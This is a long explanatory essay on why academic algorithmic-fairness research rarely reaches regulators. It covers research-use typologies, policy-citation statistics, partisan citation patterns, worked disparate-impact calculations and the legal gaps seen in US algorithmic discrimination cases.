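# The gap between academic fairness research and policymaking

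## Fairness researchers, regulators and the ways research can be used

Algorithmic fairness research is the academic study of how automated decision systems treat different groups and how to measure and reduce unequal treatment or outcomes. It has grown since the early 2010s, while governments have argued about how to regulate automated decisions in hiring, lending, policing and welfare. Researchers and policymakers (anyone in government who drafts, adopts or enforces rules) therefore deal with the same systems, but mostly with different questions about them.

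In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed a fairness test for systems that make predictions about people. Among people who would in fact repay a loan or do a job well, each group should have the same chance of a favourable decision. Anyone with three columns of data (the decision, the true outcome and the person's group) can run the test, and it works the same way for loans, parole and hiring. That generality helped the paper become widely cited. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found it to be the most cited work in the research cluster on fairness and machine learning.

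Suppose that an investigator at a US state civil-rights agency has a complaint from a Black applicant whom a retailer rejected after an automated video interview. The investigator must decide whether this retailer broke the law by using this software for this job. Most of the data on true outcomes is missing, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Even with that data, the investigator could not close the case without determining whether the software measures anything relevant to shop work and whether the retailer had a less harmful way to choose applicants. Hardt and colleagues had no reason to take up those questions.

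### A young field with a technical centre

Designers of educational and employment tests were already arguing in the 1960s over what makes a selection procedure fair. The field of algorithmic fairness is much younger. Lenders and Oloo titled their 2024 paper *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, and Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, dates the wider movement of academics, journalists and civil rights groups to a little over a decade ago. Narayanan is a computer scientist who was once part of that movement and now criticises it. The movement's best-known episode came in 2016, when reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

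The field's main conference is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which first met in 2018. Laufer and colleagues coded the 224 papers from its first four years. They classed 61% as science and engineering, 30% as humanities, social sciences or arts, and 10% as law, with some papers in more than one class. Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, which usually looked at differences in outcomes between social groups; few looked at fair procedure. About a quarter dealt with accountability, but mainly with what companies could do themselves through auditing tools and industry standards. Laufer and colleagues found the conference "largely silent" on regulation and ways of enforcing it.

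Those figures are now old, and even then legal and social-science work was growing each year. But *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work from FAccT and a sister conference up to 2025 and still found an emphasis on technical precision at the expense of social and institutional questions. Its final sample was 43 papers on trustworthiness, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

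Lenders and Oloo examined a broader set of 1,570 papers from computer science and law. The share that addressed a particular domain, such as hiring or health, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023. Legal authors addressed particular domains far more often than computer scientists did. A paper that only tested a method on the COMPAS data did not count as a paper about criminal justice. The percentages are approximate because Lenders and Oloo worked from titles and abstracts. Still, most of the literature addresses no particular setting, which makes things difficult for investigators because every complaint comes from a specific one.

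### Metrics, disparate impact and who needs which evidence

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a system's decisions or errors across groups. A simple one compares how often each group gets the favourable decision. Hardt and colleagues' metric does the same, but only among people who would have turned out well. Calibration, another common metric, requires a given risk score to correspond to the same actual risk in every group. These metrics can conflict. COMPAS satisfied calibration but failed the comparison of error rates, and a long academic dispute followed over which mattered. In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan came to treat all such metrics as diagnostics at best. A poor result may alert someone to discrimination in the wider decision process, but passing the test does not show that the process is just.

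In US law, disparate impact means that a practice is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. US enforcers use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to assess differences in selection rates. But deciding whether a practice is sufficiently justified requires examining the job itself, and fairness metrics are of little help with that.

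Legislators, rule-writing agencies, enforcers and courts all play a part in a law like this, and they need different evidence. Legislators and their staff decide whether a problem deserves a statute, so they want to know how common the harm is, whether existing law already covers it and what a new duty would cost. An agency that writes detailed rules under the statute has to turn a general phrase into something a company can carry out. It has to specify which groups to compare, over what period and with whose data, and what to do about a firm that had only forty applicants. Enforcers need the records of one employer. A judge needs evidence about the particular dispute, in a form that the other side's expert can challenge, and has to rule even when researchers disagree.

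A regulator, meaning a public body that writes or enforces fairness rules, may do both jobs and so need evidence for each. A new metric is most useful to the people drafting a rule, while a survey of how often screening software disadvantages older workers would help a legislator more. An enforcer could not use either to establish what happened at a particular retailer.

### What it means to use research

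Scholars of government were puzzled by social science's small effect on policy long before algorithms became a concern. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) describes seven things people may mean when they say research is used. Two are direct: a discovery is developed into an application, or a study answers a problem that officials already have. In the third, researchers are one set of voices among many, along with journalists, planners and interest groups. Fourth, partisans may use findings to support positions they already hold. Fifth, agencies may fund a study to deflect criticism or to borrow a well-known researcher's prestige. Sixth, research may spread slowly as a set of ideas, which Weiss called enlightenment. Seventh, research may follow the same intellectual fashions as policy.

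Later writers have used shorter lists, and three terms describe most uses of research. Instrumental use means using a research finding to make a specific decision. Conceptual use is the gradual influence of research on how policymakers understand a problem. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a decision already made.

Most researchers hope for instrumental use, which Weiss thought took an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances". There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. Someone must know what information is missing. The research must then fit the circumstances of the decision, give a clear and well-supported answer, arrive before the decision is made, make sense to the people deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests. The investigator with the video-interview complaint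 easily meets the first few conditions, but the research fails on fit, clarity and timing.

Some cases do meet every condition. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives the example of census results, which a formula converts into seats in Congress. It calls such cases uncommon, and cites an estimate that programmes chosen for their evidence received less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011. One fairness case comes close. A British police force changed its Harm Assessment Risk Tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan, who lists the case, adds that such corrections would not have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

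The field has a much better example of conceptual use. According to Narayanan, the idea that algorithms can be biased went from a fringe notion to near consensus in the mid-to-late 2010s. Journalists reported disparities, the reports created demand for more investigations, and those investigations made more news, with no single study responsible for the shift.

Weiss warned that ideas spread this way could produce "endarkenment" as easily as enlightenment. Narayanan's criticism of hiring tools illustrates the worry. People learned to check software for bias but gave less attention to whether it works, even though journalists who tested one video-analysis product found that the same interview scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. An official who has learned only to check for bias may ask for a bias audit of a tool that does not work.

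Symbolic use is harder to document inside government. The clearest example in fairness comes from companies. Vendors of hiring software have drawn a good deal of publicity from bias audits but, as far as Narayanan knows, have never opened their products to independent tests of validity. A public body could do much the same. A court system that had already bought COMPAS could cite its calibration, and opponents already set on removing it could cite its error rates. Weiss observed that advocates of almost any policy can find some research generalisation to support them, and fairness research, with its dozens of definitions of fairness, gives them an unusually wide choice. The National Research Council is less pessimistic about symbolic use than most scientists are. It reasons that once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find that evidence harder to ignore, and over time more of the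 argument is about evidence.

These uses overlap in practice, and officials often cannot say how a study affected them. Researchers still distinguish between them. When Laufer and colleagues asked people affiliated with FAccT what "impact" should mean, some said real-world influence on policies and some said changing how decision-makers think. Others feared that economic or political interests would use the scholarship to calm debate.

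### Two communities, or many networks

In the same year as Weiss's article, Nathan Caplan proposed what became known as the "two communities" theory to explain why direct use is so rare. It holds that researchers and policymakers live in separate cultures with their own languages, values and reward systems. Researchers want a reliable understanding of the world and tend to add complications, while policymakers want a workable response to a particular problem and need to reach a conclusion. *Knowledge in process?*, a study of epidemiology and local health policy, summarises Caplan's remedy as framing findings to fit policymakers' world and involving policymakers in setting research agendas and designing studies.

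Some of this clearly holds for work on AI. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a comparison of government and research texts on trustworthy AI, which found that governments and researchers use the key terms with different frequency. This suggests that they have different concerns. The contrast between Hardt's metric and the investigator's file also looks like a clear example of two cultures.

The main objection to the idea of a gap is that many overlapping networks already link research and policy, and that the important divisions are often not between researchers and policymakers. *Capturing Complex Realities* (Smith and Joyce, 2012) provides a good test of this in British public health, drawing on interviews with 61 people involved in research, policy or media work on health inequalities, among them 29 academics, 10 civil servants and 4 current or former ministers. None claimed that policy had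 been based on research evidence. Several blamed a gap between the professions, but the interviews did not support that explanation. Nearly all the policy people knew the major theories, many had done research themselves, and several of the academics held official advisory posts.

Officials took up the research selectively. They had books by the leading researchers on their shelves, and policy documents adopted those researchers' language of status and confidence but left out their argument for a more equal society. This was partly because health departments had units for diseases, risk factors and the health service, so there was an obvious unit to read evidence about diet but none to read evidence about social structure. Fairness research may have benefited from the same mechanism, since anti-discrimination law and the bodies that enforce it already existed and could use a finding about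 racial disparity. There was no equivalent body to take up the objection to detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed, which Narayanan calls an important debate without taking a side in it.

Newman, Cherney and Head (2015), in *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, used a survey of more than 2,000 Australian policy officials and 126 interviews, and concluded that the picture of researchers and policymakers as two separate communities "may be misleading and flawed". Some officials value and use academic work much more than others, and government is divided into political and administrative sides. The officials reported their own use of research, and probably overstated it somewhat. Oliver, Lorenc and Innvær (2014), in *New directions in evidence-based policy research*, go further and argue that researchers who keep describing a gap, and prescribing ways to close it, may help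 to create one.

Narayanan describes the fairness movement as an advocacy coalition, a term from political science for people in different professions who act together because they share beliefs. Its members include computer scientists, lawyers, journalists, civil rights groups, auditors and progressive lawmakers. Some policymakers therefore already belong to the same coalition as the researchers, while others are outside it. Laufer and colleagues' survey suggests that this division may be political. Of the 54 respondents who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed took part, so the exact shares mean little, but the absence of conservatives is hard to dismiss. If research reaches government through shared values, more meetings between professors and officials will do little to promote findings that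 the officials' own side dislikes. The two-communities theory describes the working conditions of researchers and policymakers better than it explains which researchers policymakers listen to.

Whether fairness research reaches regulators therefore depends on which kind of use one counts. There are few recorded cases of instrumental use. Narayanan looked back over a decade of publicised algorithmic injustices and found it surprisingly hard to name many that anyone had adequately remedied by treating them as discrimination. The same research did remarkably well when judged by conceptual use, and it did so in only a few years. Oliver and colleagues complain that scholars habitually rank direct use above indirect use, although Weiss had argued that policymakers saw more to gain from indirect use. References to academic papers in government documents are the easiest trace to count, but they can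 come from any of the three uses, and an official who picked up the idea of biased algorithms from a newspaper in 2016 will not leave one.

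## How much research reaches policy documents

Researchers usually test the claim that evidence rarely reaches government by counting policy citations, which are references to academic works in government or other policy documents. They can measure what share of a large set of papers is cited in any policy document, or what share of a large set of policy documents cites any paper. Both methods give small percentages, but these vary greatly with the set chosen. There is also no obvious level they should reach, since nobody expects policy documents to cite most particle physics papers, or expects a parking order to cite research.

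### How companies collect policy citations

Most of these counts rely on two companies. Altmetric tracks mentions of academic papers outside academic journals and added policy documents in 2014. Overton, whose database opened in 2019, specialises in policy documents. *Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) describes how the database works. Software crawls the websites of selected governments, intergovernmental organisations, think tanks and charities, downloads their documents (mostly PDFs) and picks out text that looks like a reference. It then searches a register of academic publications for the title, source and year to find the work's DOI, a permanent identifier that most journal articles now have. Adie works for Overton, so this is a reliable description but not an independent assessment.

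Overton defines policy documents broadly to include white papers, clinical guidelines, parliamentary transcripts and think-tank reports, and it counts a citation in any of them equally.

Overton misses some references because it cannot match works without a DOI and is designed to avoid false matches, even if that means missing real ones. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 17.5 million documents in the database as of June 2025. About 40% came from the United States and 67% were in English, while Asia, Africa and Latin America were underrepresented. The matching also works best on Western-style references, so it probably misses many in Japanese and Chinese documents. *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, 2026) found that the number of documents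 available from a country closely follows its World Bank governance ratings. A low count for a country may therefore mean only that its ministries put little online.

### The share of papers that policy documents cite

*How many scientific papers are mentioned in policy-related documents?* (Haunschild and Bornmann, 2016) searched Altmetric's data for 11.3 million articles and reviews published between 2000 and 2014. Policy documents mentioned 35,504 of them, or 0.32%. Even in the best-represented subject, agricultural economics and policy, the share was below 3%.

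That figure may be low partly because Altmetric then followed only a little over 100 sources, mostly in English. Haunschild and Bornmann advised against using the data to measure impact until Altmetric followed more. They gave three other possible reasons for the low share. Most papers may matter only to other scientists. People who write policy documents often aren't researchers and don't cite everything they rely on. There may also be real barriers between researchers and policymakers, the only one of these three causes that bringing the two groups together could address.

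In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with Overton's larger collection. They found that 3.9% of 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 had at least one policy citation, twelve times the share in the earlier study. The two studies cover different years and types of publication, but Overton's wider range of documents probably explains much of the difference. Publications also take time to be cited. By mid-2020, policy documents had cited 6.5% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.8% of those from 2019.

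The share of research cited in policy documents also differed widely between fields, at 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities and 0.9% in mathematics and computer science. Among the main types of research publication, conference papers had the lowest share, with 5,238 out of 1.2 million cited, about 0.4%. Much fairness research appears at conferences such as FAccT, but it would be a mistake to apply the 0.4% figure to FAccT, because many fairness papers are relevant to government, unlike most conference papers in engineering and computing.

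### The share of documents that cite research

Murat and colleagues found academic references in 7.7% of the policy documents in Overton's collection. The share was 31.0% for think tanks, 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations and 4.7% for governments. Documents on legal topics cited academic work least and were more likely to cite other policy documents. This matters for fairness research because its findings would have to be used in anti-discrimination law.

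The 4.7% figure covers every government document that Overton could find, including many that would have no reference list whatever their writers had read. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger looked only at the roughly 1.2 million government documents with at least one reference of some kind. Of these, 52% cited only policy sources, 24% cited only academic work and 24% cited both, so 48% cited some academic work. People can therefore use the same database to argue that governments ignore research, by quoting 4.7%, or that they use it, by quoting 48%.

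Trends are just as hard to measure. About 14.5% of Overton's documents cited research in June 2020, but five years later the share had fallen by almost half. Murat and colleagues suggest that this kind of decline is partly a result of Overton adding government documents faster than other kinds. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang studied a more consistent set of documents, from US congressional committees and 121 think tanks with a clear ideology. They estimated that the share citing science rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020. Think tanks accounted for much of the increase.

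### Influence without a citation, and citations without influence

Citations in policy documents miss the influence researchers have when they advise officials by phone or sit on advisory boards. In the UK, researchers with public grants must report the outcomes of their projects. Szomszor and Adie examined 67,702 of these projects and found that about 7.1% reported some influence on policy, but only 1.2% reported a citation in a policy document, clinical guideline or systematic review. Researchers have an incentive to claim influence, so the 7.1% may be too high. Still, most of the influence they reported took a form other than citation. The number of Overton citations rose with the amount of reported influence, but only moderately, with a correlation of 0.42.

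The database can also overstate research's influence, because it counts symbolic use the same way as a study that changed a decision. *From Evidence to Impact*, a study of clinical guidelines for diabetes, looked for both problems by comparing reference lists with the text. Some guidelines credited research in the text without formally citing it, and others listed a paper without crediting it in the text. Both were common even in medicine, where one would expect careful referencing, so legislation and speeches are unlikely to be referenced more carefully.

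A policy citation is weak evidence about any single paper. Policy citations are more useful for comparing fields or studying what kinds of research officials cite.

### The ivory-tower claim

Critics of publicly funded science often say that researchers study what interests them, and that outsiders neither need the results nor can tell the good ones from the bad. In the largest test of this claim for the US government, researchers used a search engine to collect about 6 million documents from .gov websites. They extracted the references from the PDFs and matched them to a database of academic publications, finding 389,896 papers cited in 43,014 government documents. They also traced papers into news stories and patents, and based their main comparisons on papers published between 2005 and 2014.

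Among the papers cited in government documents, 14.1% were in the top 1% of their field and year by academic citations, compared with the 1% expected if officials chose at random. This preference for highly cited work appeared in every field and remained after the researchers accounted for the journal, author and funding. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (Dorta-González, 2025) also found, in nearly 150,000 articles on policy topics, that academic citations had the strongest positive association with policy citations. Public money tended to go to the fields whose research was used most in government, news and patents, although use in government documents alone explained only 16% of the differences in funding per paper.

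Officials, or the specialists who draft documents for them, are far more likely than chance would predict to pick the research that academics value, which is a serious problem for the ivory-tower view. But this result covers only the selection among papers that somebody cited, so it cannot show that governments cite enough research or act on it.

Academic citations measure fame as well as quality, and officials find famous papers more easily. Personal networks may also help research reach them. In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) traced 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations and found that a small group of scientists, closely connected through international co-authorship, dominated the list. A paper with high academic standing may not fit the decision at hand, as with Hardt and colleagues' metric and the video-interview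 complaint.

In the US comparison, patents drew on computer science far more heavily than government documents did, while economics had the reverse pattern. The median gap between a paper's publication and its citation in a government document was 10 years, whereas 63% of the citations in news stories were to papers published within the year. Szomszor and Adie found a similar average age, about 10 years, for the references in Overton's documents. At that pace, most FAccT papers have not yet had time to be cited in policy documents. However, the well-connected scientists whom Asatani and colleagues identified received policy citations soon after publication.

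### Different papers for different parties

How often policy documents cite science also varies with political leaning, which an average across government does not show. Furnas and colleagues found that documents from congressional committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones. When a committee changed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents contained an average of 196 more citations to science in the next two-year term.

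The parties also cited different papers, and only 5 to 6% of the cited papers were cited by both. The overlap is low partly because a paper with a single policy citation can't have one from each party. Furnas and colleagues therefore shuffled the citations at random, keeping the totals for each paper and party the same, and found that chance alone would produce an overlap of 12 to 13%. Among papers with at least two citations in congressional documents, the overlap was 31.1%, against an expected 58.7%. In both comparisons, the parties shared about half as many papers as they would if partisanship made no difference.

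Most of the difference between the parties remained when Furnas and colleagues compared pairs of documents with nearly identical titles, so it can't be explained mainly by the parties working on different issues. In one pair, on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited work on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited work on jobs and labour supply. Of the 62 papers they cited between them, only one appeared in both documents. Neither think tank had to misuse research to produce this split, because they asked different questions about the same policy and each question has its own literature.

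The congressional figures include citations in committee documents, which contain hearing transcripts and written statements from witnesses. The majority party has a large say in who testifies. A citation may therefore show only that an invited professor had read a paper, even if no member of Congress had.

*Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), a follow-up study, found a 6.7% overlap between the parties' citations, against an expected 14.1%. The overlap was roughly half the level expected by chance in economics, but only 20 to 25% of that level in computer science. Shared citations were also sparse in research on gender, race and social inequality. Algorithmic fairness research belongs to both computer science and this group of topics. Furnas told Northwestern University's news service that "the more political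 a topic, the more partisan the science seems to be", but said that on tax policy the parties cite some of the same economists despite having different goals.

The papers that both parties did cite tended to be older and were less often preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. This could mean that agreement comes once evidence has built up, or that old, famous papers have had more chances to be cited by each side. Furnas and Wang do not claim to know the cause.

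### What the counts say about AI and fairness

Writers on AI policy rely heavily on preprints. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) examined US journal articles and other indexed publications that contained the words "AI" and "policy". In 2015, 3 out of 108 cited a preprint from the main computer-science repository. Over the decade to 2024, 2,363 out of 6,252 did. These figures show what scholars cite, not what government documents cite. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found a nearly even split between preprints and peer-reviewed articles in public comments on AI submitted to US agencies. If officials use preprints in the same way, the ten-year estimate of the lag may be too long for AI.

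Research may also reach AI policy indirectly, when a policy document cites another policy document that cites the research. In *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classed about 94% of the links to research across 9,963 AI policy documents as indirect. The method inflates that share, because citing one long report creates an indirect link to every paper in its bibliography. But the route is plausible. An official who is drafting guidance on hiring software is more likely to open an intergovernmental report on AI than the conference papers behind it, and a count of direct citations would miss those papers.

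None of these studies counts policy citations to fairness papers separately. The closest figures are for patents and software. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024), identified 1,747 papers on responsible AI from 2015 to 2022, including 557 about fairness. US patents cited 27 of the fairness papers (4.8%), and 264 (47.4%) had a code repository on GitHub, a software-sharing site.

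The 47.4% figure probably overstates practical use. Septiandri and colleagues drew some of their papers from a website that lists papers with published code, which partly explains the high share. They also removed papers with few academic citations for their age. Most of the papers with code had only one repository, which may often be the researchers' own. The patent figure is harder to inflate in this way, but companies file patents to protect inventions, so they wouldn't patent a finding that a hiring tool disadvantages older applicants. Septiandri and colleagues suggested comparing the topics of such papers with the drafting of laws such as the EU's AI Act, but didn't do so themselves.

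## How research questions differ from legal questions

Legal documents cite academic work less than other policy documents do. Part of the reason may be that a finding about fairness rarely proves what a lawyer has to prove. For example, suppose 400 men and 200 women apply to a company, and its screening software selects 120 of the men (30%) and 44 of the women (22%) for interview.

### Two tests of the same gap

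The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, here 0.22 / 0.30, or 0.73. The four-fifths rule, a US enforcement guideline, treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact, so this software falls below the threshold. It would have passed if it had selected four more women, because 48 out of 200 is 24% and 0.24 / 0.30 is exactly 0.80.

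The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance, meaning whether chance alone could easily have produced such a gap. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by luck:

z = (0.30 − 0.22) / √[0.273 × 0.727 × (1/400 + 1/200)] ≈ 2.07

The 0.273 is the share of all 600 applicants that the software selected. By convention, a z above 1.96 is significant, because chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The gap here is significant, so the company has a problem on this test too.

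If every number were halved, the software would select 60 of 200 men and 22 of 100 women. The rates and the ratio would stay the same, but z would fall to about 1.47, and the employer could argue that the difference was due to chance. The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a large platform selected 30% of 40,000 men and 27% of 20,000 women, the ratio would pass easily at 0.90, but z would be about 7.6.

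Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) write in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* that courts generally want a gap that is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, along with evidence that the challenged practice caused it. Computer scientists have often treated the four-fifths rule as the definition of disparate impact, although the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has warned that the rule may be inappropriate in some circumstances. Watkins and Chen rebutted that definition in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2024). Chien and colleagues write that the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Griggs*, but the Court decided *Griggs* in 1971 and federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978.

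The rule may not last much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, concluded in June that the EEOC guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC projected in its published plans that it would finalize the rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change the statute, and the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. Plaintiffs would have to prove the same things as before, but the 0.80 ratio that some software checks for would no longer be an official benchmark.

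### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose that someone could tell which applicants were really qualified, and that 160 of the men and 60 of the women were. The software selected 104 of those men and 39 of those women, which is 65% in both cases. It therefore meets Hardt and colleagues' "equal opportunity" metric exactly, with the same decisions that failed the four-fifths rule. Other metrics give other answers:

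| What the metric compares | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants selected | 30% (120 of 400) | 22% (44 of 200) |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 65% (104 of 160) | 65% (39 of 60) |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 6.7% (16 of 240) | 3.6% (5 of 140) |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 87% (104 of 120) | 89% (39 of 44) |

Green (2022) explains in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* why better software can't even out all four rows, using the two standards behind the dispute over COMPAS. "Separation" requires equal error rates for men and women, both among the qualified and among the unqualified. "Sufficiency" is close to calibration, and here it means that a selected man and a selected woman are equally likely to be qualified.

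To achieve separation here, the software would have to select unqualified women at the men's rate of 6.7%, which means about 9 of them instead of 5. It would then select 48 women, of whom 39, or 81%, were qualified, compared with 87% of the selected men. Making the error rates equal has widened the gap in what selection means. (This version would also just pass the four-fifths rule, by adding four unqualified women.)

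Soon after the COMPAS story, computer scientists proved that this conflict is general. No system can satisfy both standards unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate of the outcome, and Green calls both situations "exceedingly rare". In the example, 40% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified, so any system that predicts imperfectly will fail at least one of the standards.

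For researchers, this result made the choice between metrics the central problem. A US court, by contrast, looks first at the selection rates. The two figures of 65% would come up later, if at all, as part of the employer's defence.

### What a court asks after the numbers

*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) sets out the stages of a disparate-impact claim under Title VII. The applicant must identify a particular employment practice that causes the disparity, which has been a serious obstacle when people make the decisions. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because thousands of managers using their own discretion did not amount to a common practice. Software is easier to identify as a particular practice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge described a screening system used by many employers as a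 "unified policy" and provisionally allowed a nationwide collective action.

The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) reduces this to one question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

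Answering it requires examining how "qualified" is measured. The example assumed 160 qualified men and 60 qualified women, but a real company would have to rely on something like supervisors' ratings of people it had already hired. If the supervisors underrated women, the true number of qualified women is above 60, and the matching 65% figures mean the software is equally good at reproducing the supervisors' opinions of men and of women. The equal opportunity metric is calculated as if the ratings were accurate. An investigator would want to know who gave them, whether they reflect the work, and whether anything the software measures is related to it.

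An employer who proves all this can still lose if the worker shows that a different practice would meet the employer's needs without the same unjustified harm, according to a legal guide from the National Women's Law Center (2026), an advocacy group. The employer must also have refused to adopt that practice. Lawyers use the term "less discriminatory alternative" for a practice or model that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity between groups.

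The company's software selected 164 people, of whom 143 were qualified. Suppose a second model also selects 164 people, 143 of them qualified, but picks 116 men and 48 women. The impact ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.83 with no loss to the company. That second model could decide the case, but someone has to build it, because measuring the first model would not show that such an alternative exists.

The second model might do worse on the equal opportunity metric. If the 143 qualified people it selected were 101 men and 42 women, it would have selected 63% of the qualified men and 70% of the qualified women. A researcher ranking the two models by that metric would choose the first, but a lawyer for the rejected women would want the second.

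### What investigators lacked in fifteen cases

To find out where research falls short, Chien and colleagues searched legal databases and agency records up to May 2025 for real disputes. They found 15 US actions alleging algorithmic discrimination, including lawsuits, complaints to regulators and official investigations. Their full table lists seven as settled, although their text describes one of these, against Navy Federal Credit Union, as ongoing. Five were pending, one was dismissed, one was closed, and one ended with a finding of no deliberate discrimination. The table lists no final ruling that an algorithm had an unlawful disparate impact. The list is incomplete because many state and agency records never reach a searchable database.

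They identified five gaps in the research, and the one most closely tied to legal doctrine is the lack of efficient ways to find a less discriminatory alternative. Homeowners who sued State Farm in 2022 alleged that its claims software subjected Black policyholders to greater scrutiny, and their complaint raised the question of whether an equally valid method would reduce the effect. Such methods probably exist, because many different models can reach nearly the same accuracy on a task, and these models can treat groups differently. But existing techniques either give up some accuracy or search through huge numbers of models with no guarantee of finding the best one. Allstate agreed to a new pricing algorithm when it settled a race discrimination case in 2007, but the settlement papers don't describe how the algorithm was developed.

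The second gap is what Chien and colleagues call cascading bias, where one system's output becomes another's input. Rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent over a tenant-screening score that drew on credit scores, which tend to be lower for Black and Hispanic applicants. They also argued that the score misjudged people with housing vouchers, which guarantee the landlord's rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it treats voucher holders. Researchers have many methods for correcting a single biased score, but few for measuring how a disparity grows as it passes through several scores.

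The third gap is quantifying disparate impact, which is much harder for some systems than for others. The Apple Card case involved a fairly simple lending decision. After complaints that the card discriminated against women, New York's financial regulator used regression analysis to account for differences in applicants' finances and found no unlawful discrimination. Facebook's system for delivering housing adverts was much harder to assess. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to build a new system to reduce the differences between the people eligible to see an advert and those who saw it.

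Regression results also depend on which variables the analyst controls for, and that choice can't be made on statistical grounds alone. An analyst who controls for credit scores removes their contribution from the measured disparity, but the SafeRent plaintiffs were complaining about that very contribution. A regulator or court has to decide whether a credit score is a legitimate factor in a particular decision.

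Fourth, investigators work with incomplete information, while most academic methods assume that the analyst has all the data. Companies may document their systems badly or withhold records. The mortgage applicants who sued Navy Federal could point to racial disparities only because federal law makes lenders report mortgage data. The nearest equivalent in employment, the annual EEO-1 report, covers the race and sex of a company's workforce but not of rejected applicants, and the EEOC plans to abolish it.

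The last gap is missing data on race or sex. Allstate kept no record of its policyholders' race, so nobody could send notices to the people the settlement covered. Investigators often estimate race from a person's surname and neighbourhood, and the Meta settlement prescribed a version of this method. Errors in those estimates carry over into the measured disparity, and they can decide the result when few people are involved. In the hiring example, wrongly recording four of the selected men as women would raise the ratio from 0.73 to 0.80.

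Chien and colleagues inferred these gaps from complaints and settlements without asking investigators what would have changed the outcome, so the study can't show that better methods would have won more cases. At least one of the 15 cases needed no new methods. The EEOC alleged that recruiting software at the tutoring company iTutorGroup automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled for $365,000. Companies can also withhold their records no matter how good the algorithms are. Researchers could probably help most directly by finding alternative models, because the law already has a defined use for them.

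### When the correction may be illegal

If the company accepts that it has a problem, the obvious technical fix is to lower the cut-off score for women until enough of them pass. Hardt and colleagues' method similarly sets different thresholds for different groups. But since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores for employment tests according to race or sex, so this fix would probably be unlawful in hiring.

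The problem extends well beyond cut-off scores. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, notes in *Algorithmic Fairness & the Law* that most techniques for reducing bias use protected characteristics or close substitutes for them, whereas US anti-discrimination law strongly prefers decisions made without considering them.

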